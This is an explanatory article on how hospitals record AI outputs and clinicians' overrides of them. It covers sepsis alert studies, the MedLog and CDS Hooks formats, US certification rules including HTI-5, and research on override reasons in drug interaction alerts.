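# Recording AI Recommendations and Human Overrides in Decision Records

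## What a decision record is and where AI outputs end up

A decision record is everything that an institution and its suppliers store, in any location, about one decision affecting one person. Doctors, loan officers and caseworkers now often make such decisions with an AI output on the screen. The output may be an alert that fires when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, a score from a statistical model, or text from a generative model. The decision-maker may follow the output, depart from it or never look at it, and the decision record may not show which.

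Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that injures the body's own organs, are one example. Early treatment saves lives. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that hundreds of US hospitals run the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic patient records. The study found that the model produces many alerts and that only a small share of them are correct.

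*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how another such alert works in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, a platform on Amazon's cloud servers collects each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines. A neural network called COMPOSER uses them to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. The platform then writes this risk score, with the factors that contributed most to it, into a flowsheet, a table of measurements in the patient's electronic chart. If the score is above a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can answer "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". In about 5.9% of cases, nurses chose none of the three.

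### What a complete record would hold

Suppose a nurse answers "no infection suspected" and the patient turns out to have sepsis. Someone trying to understand that decision a year later would need seven items.

| Item | In the sepsis example |
|---|---|
| Output as shown | The exact score, wording and contributing factors on the nurse's screen at that moment |
| Model version and inputs | Which release of the network ran, with what threshold, on which laboratory results and vital signs |
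| Who saw it and when | The nurse's identity, and the times at which the alert appeared and closed |
| The person's own view beforehand | Whether the nurse already suspected an infection |
| Action taken | The nurse's answer, and the tests and drugs that staff then ordered |
| Reason | Why the nurse saw no infection |
| Outcome | Whether the patient developed sepsis, and what followed |

An output recalculated later may differ from the one staff saw, so it cannot replace a record of the original. HSSIB's *Sepsis* (2025), an investigation by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, concerned Lorna, a patient who died in July 2024. Her hospital used NEWS2, a rule-based score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. At noon on the day before her death, a nurse wrote a score of 4 in the paper notes, leaving out two points for the oxygen she was receiving. The correct score was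 6, which would have called for a doctor. With a 4, she stayed on four-hourly observations, and by the next set, at 15:22, her score was 8. Anyone who recalculated the noon score from the stored vital signs would get a 6 and might wrongly conclude that staff, who had seen a 4, had ignored a warning.

Software can capture several of these items automatically, but it has to ask for the person's own view before the output appears, and designers seldom plan for that. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard called MedLog, with nine fields for every run of a medical model: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as reasoning traces, the outputs, the outcomes and the user's feedback. These cover most of the table, but there is no field for what the clinician thought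 beforehand, and a reason for disagreeing would have to go under feedback. Other formats record less. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compared existing formats for logging decisions in medicine and elsewhere, and found none that combined the context and logic of a decision with human overrides and timing.

### Three places of storage

The seven items can lie in three places: the official record, the system log and the vendor's servers.

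The official record is the file that the institution treats as its account of the case, such as a patient's chart, a loan file or an agency's case file. What belongs in it depends partly on policy. US hospitals have to define both a "legal health record" and a "designated record set", the second of which federal privacy rules require. *Designated Record Set*, a brief from AHIMA, the professional association for health records staff, says that hospitals have struggled for years to reconcile the two. Texas State University excludes from its designated record set any health information that serves purposes other than decisions about the individual. By that test, the set would seem to include a sepsis score that a nurse acts on but not a log that engineers keep to check the model's accuracy.

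The system log is the software's automatic record of who did what and when. Hospitals call it the audit log or audit trail. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* prints some sample rows, each with a worker's number, a patient's number, a time and an action such as "FLOWSHEETS DATA SAVED". *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* points out that ordinary users of the chart do not see these rows. The rows also may not preserve what was on the screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reports an attempt to find out which messages had been in doctors' inboxes when an alert arrived. The logs kept no past versions of the inbox, so the researchers had to collect a year of earlier messages and work out which ones were still there. Noori and colleagues add that hospital audit logs do not capture the use of AI models.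 A log may therefore show that a nurse opened a chart at 14:05 without showing what score the nurse saw.

The company that supplies or hosts the AI may keep the inputs, the model version and intermediate drafts that never reach the institution's own files on its servers. Generative tools leave a lot of this material. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, one AI transcription workflow can produce audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own rules on access and retention.

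A decision can therefore be fully recorded in one system and missing from another. In San Diego, the cloud platform handles every input to the score, while the chart receives the score and its leading factors. If a doctor's note then reads "no sign of infection", someone who read only the note would not learn that there had been an alert. Some lawyers recommend this kind of separation. Alaap Shah of the law firm Epstein Becker Green advises hospitals to put clinician-reviewed content in the chart, apply a retention policy to drafts, and keep logs and confidence scores in a separate technical file.

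### Agreement and override

An override is a final decision that departs from what the AI output recommended. Agreement is a final decision that matches the output, whether or not the output influenced it. Agreements and overrides can be counted because both definitions compare the recommendation with the decision and don't depend on what the person was thinking. Someone still has to decide what the output recommends. The COMPOSER alert warns of a risk but does not specify an action, so "will notify MD immediately" counts as agreement only if one assumes that the alert recommends calling a doctor. Three other kinds of case are also hard to classify under these definitions.

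If nobody reads an alert and the patient goes untreated, the decision departs from the recommendation, so a literal count would add an override even though nobody considered the recommendation. The override rate avoids this if its denominator includes only recommendations that someone could have overridden, which excludes alerts that nobody saw. In TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis system at five US hospitals, clinicians can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The override rate among evaluated alerts is therefore at most 62%, since some of the unconfirmed alerts were only paused. Counting the unanswered alerts as overrides raises that maximum to about 66%. The difference is small because clinicians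 evaluated most alerts. In most systems, according to the same paper, users respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, and there the choice of denominator could determine the result.

It is also hard to establish that someone read an alert. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* distinguishes pop-ups, which block the screen until the user acknowledges them, from scores shown passively on a flowsheet or dashboard. A passive score may leave no trace of having been read, and the click that dismisses a pop-up is only weak evidence that the user read it. For example, Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) instructs nurses to clear a rule-based sepsis alert with a red X, which a nurse can do without reading the alert.

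Another difficulty is that a decision counts as agreement even if the person would have made it without the AI and the output changed nothing. This is probably common with sepsis alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the first version of Epic's model gave clinicians in two county emergency departments a median lead time of 0 minutes, and doctors interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely learned anything new from such alerts. Even a detailed log may not show whether the AI affected a decision. In an intensive care unit in Bern, MedLog data showed that the chance of a new lactate test, a standard check for circulatory failure, was 74% in the four hours after an AI alarm and 60% in comparison periods. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have ordered the test because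 they noticed the patient getting worse at the same time as the model detected it.

Recording a person's own view before they see the AI's helps separate independent agreement from a change of mind. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before they saw the AI's diagnosis and again afterwards. Their first diagnosis matched the AI's in 801 of 1,300 assessments. In the other 499, they switched to the AI's answer 395 times. A record of only the final diagnoses would not distinguish those 395 switches from the diagnoses that had matched all along. This was a reader study, however, and clinicians in a busy emergency department have less time to write down an opinion before each alert.

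A log that equates dismissal with disagreement can also record agreement as an override. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts for patients they were already evaluating for sepsis. They agreed with the alerts they dismissed. San Diego's "treatment/workup in progress" button is for this situation.

Finally, people sometimes follow only part of a recommendation. San Diego's standard sepsis treatment includes lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids, and a doctor might order the tests but hold back the antibiotics. Read strictly, the definition counts any departure as an override, which leaves out the parts the doctor followed. *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, a study protocol on reducing older patients' medicines,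 instead has doctors mark each AI recommendation as fully, partially or not adopted, and give reasons for the last two.

The labels greatly affect the totals. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a rule-based alert about blood pressure in kidney patients, which fired 1,243 times. The software logged 742 of these firings (59.6%) as overrides. But in 650 of the 742, the user had chosen "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", which look more like postponements than refusals. In 11 more, the user planned to order a different dose, which is partial agreement. Excluding both groups leaves 81 overrides, about 6.5% of firings.

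### Who reads the record

Four kinds of reader come to a decision record afterwards, and they need different things from it.

The next professional to treat the patient needs the current output and what colleagues made of it, in a form they can read in seconds. In Lorna's case, half of this was missing. On the afternoon she deteriorated, a doctor assessed her remotely from an electronic record that contained her vital signs, NEWS2 scores and blood results. The nurse's description of her as drowsy and sweaty was on paper. The doctor told HSSIB that those details would have pointed to something much more serious.

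An auditor, by contrast, needs thousands of decisions in a uniform format, including the alerts nobody acted on. Noori and colleagues examined 223,840 records on 212 patients in Bern and found that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. The unit stopped sending those alarms. They also found that the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as laboratory results went out of date, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A clinician could easily have mistaken the falling score for improvement. To find the fault, the researchers needed the inputs and their timestamps as well as the scores.

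The person affected needs to learn that an AI output played a part, what it was, and how the professional interpreted it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends that the record identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation. The person's access to the material depends partly on where it is kept and what the institution calls it. In *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Tanya Albert Henry reported on a Washington State patient who asked for the audio of a video appointment, which an outside company's system had recorded to draft the doctor's note. The trial judge held that the recording served an "administrative purpose", which exempted it from the state's law on patient access to records.

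A court needs to know what the decision-maker knew at the time and why they departed from the output. It can obtain material that patients cannot through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data. Relias Media's *Ignored Red Flags in ED Missed Sepsis Claims* reports that plaintiffs in missed sepsis cases can use disregarded alerts to prove negligence, and quotes advice that staff who disagree with an alert should do more than click it closed.

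### Two claims about decision records

Supporters of fuller records claim that such records make responsibility traceable. If the chart, the log and the vendor's data together show what the nurse saw, thought and did, a later reader can work out whether a failure began with the model, the nurse or the hospital's procedures. Shah, of Epstein Becker Green, similarly argues that the separate technical file lets a hospital show that it managed the risk responsibly.

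The competing claim is that records change what people do or misstate what happened. People who know that an answer will stay on file may answer differently, or avoid answering. The nurses in Lorna's hospital were reluctant to answer the first question on the sepsis screening form, whether the patient had signs or symptoms of infection, because they did not want to commit to a diagnosis. A record can also be wrong by accident. Staff recorded Lorna as alert in every NEWS2 score on the assessment unit, although the doctor who examined her that evening found her confused. HSSIB calculated that her last score before that examination, a 9, should have been a 12. Both scores call for an emergency response, so leaving out her confusion probably mattered less for her treatment at that point than for anyone relying on the scores to learn how ill she had been.

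## Whether medical records keep the output the clinician saw

A hospital's ability to recover the output the clinician saw depends mostly on how the tool delivered it. A pop-up alert usually leaves a trace because it appears at a definite moment and the clinician has to respond to it. A risk score that updates in the background may be saved only as its latest value, and AI marks on a scan may stay in the image archive without reaching the patient's chart. If a doctor consults a chat tool outside the record system, the hospital may have no record of the output.

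### Four kinds of output

For a pop-up alert, the record system typically stores which alert fired, the patient, the user, the time, and which button the user pressed. Researchers could tell postponements from refusals in the blood pressure alert for kidney patients because the log included the users' answers. But a log may identify an alert only by a name or number, without its wording. If the hospital has since edited the alert and didn't keep the older versions, anyone who looks it up later will find text that the clinician never saw.

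Scores that update are harder to recover. In San Diego, the hourly sepsis scores accumulate in the flowsheet because the designers chose to keep them. A dashboard that overwrites each score with the next keeps no history unless someone arranges to store the old scores. Even with the full series, a later reader has to work out which score was on the screen when the nurse looked.

If nobody stored the score, an engineer might try to recompute it. The engineer would need the inputs as they stood at the time, but the chart may have changed since then, because staff correct wrong entries and some laboratory results arrive hours after the blood was drawn. The calculation must also use the original time, because a score can fall merely because laboratory results have gone out of date, as in Bern. The engineer would also need the same model with the same alert threshold. Vendors replace their models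 (Epic has issued two versions of its sepsis model), and a hospital that runs the software on a vendor's servers may be unable to run the old one.

Hospitals usually keep medical scans and any saved AI marks in an image archive, and the radiologist's written report in the chart. An AI tool that outlines a suspected tumor can save the outline to the archive either as an extra picture with the outline drawn in or as a separate file that viewing software lays over the scan. It can also display the outline without saving it. The extra picture is better evidence of what the radiologist saw, because an overlay may look different if the software's settings change. With either format, the report may read "no suspicious mass" without mentioning that the AI tool had outlined one, and someone who has only the chart would not know to ask for the archived files.

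A chat tool on a doctor's phone or in a separate browser window has no connection to the chart. The question and answer stay in the doctor's account with the company that runs the tool, for as long as its settings and policies allow. The chart contains only what the doctor chooses to write down. Asking the question again later is not a reliable way to recover the original answer, because generative models can give different answers to the same question, companies change the models behind their products, and the answer depended on exactly how the doctor described the patient.

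### How a record system reports an override

Many alerts come from a program outside the record system, sometimes one that another company runs. The two then need a common format for reporting what the clinician did with the advice. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards organization HL7, provides one ("CDS" stands for clinical decision support). The program that gives the advice, which HL7 calls a service, can be anything from a simple rule to a neural network. An exchange goes as follows:

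1. A clinician does something that triggers a request, such as opening a patient's chart or signing an order. HL7 calls the trigger a hook.
2. The record system sends the service a request. It contains a unique number for that occasion and details such as the identifiers of the user, the patient and the hospital visit. The record system can attach medical data, or give the service a temporary pass to fetch the data itself.
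3. The service replies, ideally within about half a second, with one or more "cards". A card has a short summary. It can also have suggestions that the clinician accepts with a click, and a list of reasons for rejecting the advice.
4. The record system may display the card. The clinician accepts a suggestion, dismisses the card with or without a reason, or ignores it.
5. If the clinician accepted or dismissed the card, the record system can report this to the service in a feedback message.

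Suppose a service warns of sepsis in a patient who is already on antibiotics, and the doctor dismisses the card. The feedback message could look like this:

```json
{
  "feedback": [
    {
      "card": "3f0a6c52-8d1e-4b7a-9c35-61e2d07b94af",
      "outcome": "overridden",
      "overrideReason": {
        "reason": {
          "code": "already-treating",
          "system": "urn:example:sepsis-reasons"
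        },
        "userComment": "Antibiotics started at 13:40."
      },
      "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-11-12T14:05:31Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The long string after "card" identifies the card that the doctor dismissed. The outcome can only be "accepted" or "overridden". The coded reason comes from the list that the service supplied with the card, and "system" names that list. The comment is the doctor's own text. The timestamp records when the doctor acted, so the message does not show how long the card had been on the screen. HL7 requires the card, the outcome and the time, but the reason and the comment are optional.

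The message leaves out the patient, the doctor, the wording of the card and any score it displayed. An investigator would have to match the card's identifier to the service's copy of the card, and the card to the original request. If the service has deleted its copy, the message shows only that someone dismissed a card at 14:05. Some cards have no identifier, so the record system cannot report on them at all. One of HL7's sample cards offers two override reasons, "Patient refused" and "Contraindicated", but has no identifier.

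The exchange may not preserve the inputs either. When a service fetches the medical data itself, the request holds little more than identifiers and a temporary access token, which lasts 300 seconds in HL7's example. Anyone checking the advice a year later then depends on what the service saved. The service may not have identified its model to the record system, because the standard fields for describing a service include a title and a description but no version number.

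All of this assumes that feedback is switched on. HL7 makes accepting feedback optional for services, and only recommends that record systems be able to send it.

### What an ignored card leaves behind

If the clinician never interacts with a card, the record system sends no feedback, partly because the clinician might still act on the card later. The service therefore has no record of whether the clinician read and disregarded the card or the card never reached the screen. The record system may have logged the display, but that entry stays in the hospital.

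The service may also receive no feedback when a clinician agrees with a card. HL7 allows the outcome "accepted" only when the clinician has accepted at least one suggestion on the card, and a card that gives only a risk score has no suggestion to accept. If a doctor reads the score, agrees, and orders blood cultures from the usual menu, the service receives nothing, just as it would if the doctor had ignored the card.

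This could badly distort an override rate. Suppose 100 such cards appear. The doctor agrees and orders tests in 40 cases, dismisses the card in 30, and doesn't read it in the other 30. The service receives 30 messages, all of them overrides. An override rate calculated from the feedback alone would be 100%, although doctors dismissed only 30 of the 70 cards they read.

Partial agreement has the opposite problem. When a doctor accepts one of three suggestions, the system sends an "accepted" message that lists only that one, even though the decision is an override under the strict definition. A reader can find the two rejected suggestions only by comparing the message with the original card, and the doctor may never have had a place to explain why they were rejected.

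HL7 also lets a service return a "system action", such as a change to an order, which the record system may apply without showing the clinician anything. In that case, a feedback message has no card to refer to, so an output that took effect without human review can leave less feedback than one a doctor dismissed.

### What US certification requires

Federal rules on record software could in principle close some of these gaps. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for such software. The program is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certification to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programs. Its rules specify what the software must be able to do, but don't require hospitals to use every function or to keep the results for any set time.

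The most relevant criterion is 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). It took this form under a 2023 rule known as HTI-1, and it divides decision support into two categories. Evidence-based interventions turn a guideline or clinical study into a rule, such as an alert at a fixed blood pressure. Predictive interventions produce an output using relationships learned or derived from data. According to Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*, the predictive category can include anything from algebraic equations to machine learning, and examples include tools that predict sepsis or judge whether an image contains a malignant tumor. Generative models probably belong there too, if the developer of certified software supplies them and clinicians use them to support decisions. A chat tool that a doctor opens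 separately would not be covered.

For evidence-based interventions, the software must let users give feedback and must let designated staff export that feedback in a form that a computer can process. The regulation lists six items as a minimum. They differ somewhat from the contents of a CDS Hooks message:

| Detail | CDS Hooks feedback message | Certified software's feedback export |
|---|---|---|
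| Which advice | Identifier of the card | The intervention |
| What the user did | "Accepted" or "overridden" | Action taken |
| Why | Optional code and comment | User feedback, if any |
| Who | Absent, but the original request can identify the user | User |
| When | Date and time | Date |
| Where | Absent | Location |
| Patient | Absent, but the original request can identify the patient | Not in the minimum list |
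| Output as shown | Absent, but on the original card | Not in the minimum list |
| Model version | Absent | Not in the minimum list |

With the six items required in the export, a hospital can count how often doctors in one clinic dismiss an alert. It cannot reconstruct an individual decision, because those items do not identify the patient or include what the alert said. Developers can include more items.

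The larger gap is that the duty does not cover predictive interventions. A hospital's certified software must be able to export what clinicians did with a fixed blood pressure alert, but it need not be able to export what they did with the output of a neural network. A later investigator would have more need of the neural network record, because a fixed rule is much easier to reapply to old data than a model that the vendor has since replaced. According to ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024), the duty also excludes some simpler tools, namely evidence-based interventions that use none of a specified set of data elements. The regulation mentions checks for drug interactions and drug allergies separately from the interventions that the duty covers, which suggests that these common alerts are excluded too.

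For predictive interventions, HTI-1 instead required information about the model. Software developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users for each predictive tool they supplied. These amounted to a label, often called a model card, covering the tool's developer and funding, intended patients, known risks, underlying data, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to analyze and reduce risks to the tool's validity, fairness, safety and privacy, among other things.

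The label described the tool in general and contained no information about individual patients. It also would not have shown which version of a model a nurse saw. The attributes for evidence-based interventions included release and revision dates, but those for predictive interventions covered only how and how often the developer updated the model. Developers could also mark some items as unavailable, including everything about testing on outside data, so a label could comply with the rule without giving a hospital evidence that the model worked elsewhere.

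### What HTI-5 removed and what it kept

In October 2026 ONC withdrew the label through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5. Its stated purpose is to reduce the burden on developers. The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some amendments following on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by the Government Accountability Office.

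The duty to export feedback, in paragraph (ii) of the decision support criterion, appears to have survived. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the removals as paragraphs (iv) and (v), on source attributes, paragraph (vi), on risk management, and a related duty to keep the model information and risk practices up to date. Removing paragraph (iv) would also remove the attributes for evidence-based interventions, such as the study or guideline behind an alert. Certified software would then still have to export a doctor's response to a guideline-based alert, but would no longer have to identify the guideline.

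HHS also kept the audit log requirements, though they came closer to being removed. ASTP/ONC's December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed many older criteria from the program. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that these included all 13 on privacy and security. Among the 13 are the requirements that software record who did what with a patient's information and protect that log from tampering. HHS kept the criteria after most commenters objected. Healthcare providers feared that developers would drop the functions to save money, and that hospitals would then have to check whether their software had them. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract.

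For AI outputs this preserves only a minimum, since the criteria concern access to patient information and not what an AI model displayed.

Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), summarizes ONC's reasons for dropping the model information: clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. According to Gayed, ONC also said it had not seen benefits large enough to justify the cost. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

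A large majority of commenters on the label wanted to keep it. Some argued that its main readers were the hospital teams who buy software and monitor its safety, so low use at the bedside was irrelevant. Nonalgorithmic agrees and adds that many decision support tools fall outside FDA review. The objection about readership seems strong, because ONC can infer little about whether a purchasing committee opened the labels from evidence that nurses on a ward did not. The argument about bargaining power that helped save the security criteria also applies here, since a small hospital that cannot insist on an audit log probably cannot insist on validation data.

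The loss matters more for judging a clinician's response than for reconstructing what the clinician saw. Suppose a doctor dismissed a sepsis alert because the model was known to perform badly in patients with cancer. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on what the developer had disclosed at the time. From December 28, a hospital will have that disclosure only if it asked for it and kept a dated copy. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every model update.

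The essay also advises hospitals to record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. It illustrates the value of such records with figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human clinicians reviewed the cases, the approval rate was 84%. If the reviewers reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that it had not, or about 58%. Calculating that share requires a record of the AI's answer before human review as well as the final decision. The figures show that the reviewers often changed the result, but not who was right when they and the AI differed.

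### What belongs in the chart

None of these rules specifies how much a clinician should write in the chart about an AI output. The malpractice and surgical guidance described earlier favors noting the output or the reason for disagreeing with it, while Shah, the lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, prefers to keep much of the AI material in a separate technical file.

The main practical argument for using the chart is that colleagues read it. A doctor on the next shift cannot see the system log, so they may waste time on an alert someone has already investigated or miss a colleague's doubts about the diagnosis. A reason written on the same day is also more credible than an explanation given two years later. Clinicians may wrongly think they have already put a reason in the chart. Under CDS Hooks, a comment typed into an alert can go to the service that issued the alert, and the next doctor will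 not see it unless the record system also copies it into the chart.

One argument against copying every AI output into the clinical note is that it would make the doctor's own reasoning hard to find. A patient in intensive care might receive a new risk score every hour. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model labels, which gives this argument some support. But the labels contained general facts about a tool, and a colleague's response to an alert about a particular patient is likely to be more useful. Copied scores also go out of date. "Sepsis risk low" in a morning note could mislead someone who reads it in the evening, after the score has risen.

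The other argument concerns legal exposure. A sentence such as "AI indicated high risk of sepsis, I disagree" would help a plaintiff if the patient turned out to have sepsis. But leaving it out only helps the hospital if no other trace of the alert exists. If the system log shows that the alert fired and the doctor dismissed it, the plaintiff can still prove the warning, and the chart contains no reason for dismissing it. The incentive to leave out the output is stronger for chat tools outside the record system, because the doctor's note may be the only evidence the hospital has that anyone consulted one.

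The two camps may agree on more than they appear to. Shah also wants content that a clinician has reviewed to go into the chart, and a doctor's own reason for rejecting an alert would seem to qualify. They disagree mainly about the machine's raw scores, drafts and confidence levels. A short entry could largely satisfy both sides: "14:05, sepsis alert reviewed. Fever began during transfusion. Cultures sent, antibiotics held for now." It gives colleagues the time, the output, the action and the reason, and a reader who needs the exact score can use the timestamp to look for it in the log, provided the hospital stored it.

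## Overrides and override reasons in clinical alerts

When clinicians reject an alert, they usually enter the reason in the alert window by choosing from a menu or typing a few words. Hospitals have stored such reasons for more than 20 years, and researchers have compared some of them with what the clinicians then did. Nearly all of this evidence comes from alerts that follow fixed rules, especially drug interaction alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that can be dangerous together.

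### Four events that logs merge

A clinician can ignore an alert, close it without giving a reason, override it with a reason, or accept it and then not carry out the advice. Logs often fail to distinguish these responses. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, has an override rate of about 90%. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this figure includes alerts whose only button is "OK". A clinician who reads and closes one of these alerts appears to have rejected it.

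A recorded acceptance can also mislead, because the doctor may not complete the order. When doctors accepted the blood pressure alert for kidney patients, the recommended orders went into a shopping cart and still had to be signed. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors placed the recommended blood test in the cart in 28.2% of firings and signed only 32.5% of those orders, so the alert led directly to a signed order for the test in about 9% of firings. However, doctors who received the alert signed orders matching its advice more often than doctors who didn't receive it (49.9% against 34.6%). Some of them probably followed the advice later, outside the alert, so an unsigned order does not show that the doctor rejected the advice.

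Doctors may also change an order in response to an alert and then change it back. In a Seoul emergency department, the software showed warnings as text beside the order and did not require a response. An earlier study there used only the logs, counted an override whenever the order stayed the same, and found an override rate of 61.9%. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, read the charts behind 382 alerts, also counted cases where the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours, and found a rate of 92.9%. The rates are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its supplier of drug rules. But 182 of the 382 alerts were classed as not overridden in the logs, and Park and colleagues must have reclassified at least 155 of these as overrides after reading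 the charts.

The override rate depends on the method of counting. Suppose a hospital displays 1,000 alerts. Clinicians ignore 300, close 300 without a reason, override 250 with a reason and accept 150. The 300 closed alerts include 200 that have only an "OK" button and recommend nothing. Clinicians carry out 50 of the 150 recommendations they accept.

| What counts as an override | Denominator | Override rate |
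|---|---|---|
| Overrides with a reason (250) | All alerts displayed (1,000) | 25% |
| Those, plus alerts closed without a reason (550) | All alerts displayed (1,000) | 55% |
| The same 550 | Alerts that got a response (700) | 79% |
| The same, minus the "OK" alerts (350) | Responses to alerts that recommended something (500) | 70% |
| Those, plus alerts accepted but not carried out (450) | Responses to alerts that recommended something (500) | 90% |

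The last row comes closest to measuring final decisions that departed from the advice, but to calculate it the hospital must check orders and charts as well as the alert log. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Differences between hospitals and alerts explain some of that range, but differences in counting could also explain much of it.

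### What a logged reason proves

It is tempting to treat a logged reason as showing why the clinician disagreed. That inference needs four premises:

1. The clinician disagreed with the alert and had a reason.
2. The menu offered that reason.
3. The clinician chose it truthfully.
4. The clinician entered it when making the decision, and about that alert.

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million alerts from ten US healthcare organizations. Clinicians overrode 91% of the alerts and chose a reason from a menu for 71% of the overrides. In 11,969 cases, the reason amounted to agreement with the alert, such as a plan to order the new drug and stop the other one. That plan would resolve the interaction, but the log still shows an override.

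A missing reason doesn't show that the clinician had none. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined six VA medical centers that required a typed reason for overriding the most serious interaction alerts. The field was blank in 53% of those overrides, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that an override happened. They rarely typed anything, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

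The best evidence on the reasons behind such entries comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), a study of drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, picked eight overrides at random from each, and compared the entered reasons with the patients' charts. In 80 of these 496 overrides, the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed no explanation. The charts contained a possible reason for 70 of the 80, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. The prescribers may well have had good reasons that they didn't bother to enter, but a reviewer can't be sure that a possible reason found in a chart was the prescriber's.

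The menus of override reasons in the ten organizations had between 3 and 100 options. Seven of the ten offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and many of them used a single list for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians chose an irrelevant reason 84,911 times, in about 4% of the overrides with a reason. The share of wrong reasons is probably higher, since a clinician who clicks at random will sometimes pick one that sounds relevant.

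A short menu can also leave out the true reason. Prescribers in the study by Slight and colleagues could not choose "not clinically significant", which was the second most common category across the ten organizations. A prescriber who thought an alert was unimportant had to choose "other" or something less accurate.

Customizing the list of override reasons to the type of alert helps somewhat. *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts* (Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial in which 22 clinicians used both a general list and a customized one. They gave a reason that fitted the alert more often with the customized list, but they entered nonsense about as often with either. Even a reason that fits the alert may be false.

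**Truthfulness.** Slight and colleagues checked three of the reasons against the charts, for overrides that they had already judged appropriate:

| Reason the prescriber chose | What the reviewers looked for | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | The relevant test, ordered within a set time | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
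| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time on the newer drug to judge | 63 of 78 (80.8%) |

Overall, the charts supported 127 of 234 reasons (54%). They supported the claim about the past more often than the two promises. A prescriber may have meant to order a test and forgotten, so an unkept promise does not prove that the statement was false. But for these prescribers, inferring from "will monitor" in a log that the monitoring took place would be wrong more often than right. They overrode alerts the most, and others may keep their promises more often.

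"Will monitor" was also the first option on the menu, and prescribers chose it alone in 43.9% of overrides. The next three options, in menu order, accounted for 16.9%, 15.7% and 0.4%. This pattern could arise because busy people click near the top of a list or because the designers put the most common reasons first. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get on with their work, but they didn't measure this. A hospital could test it by shuffling the order of the options.

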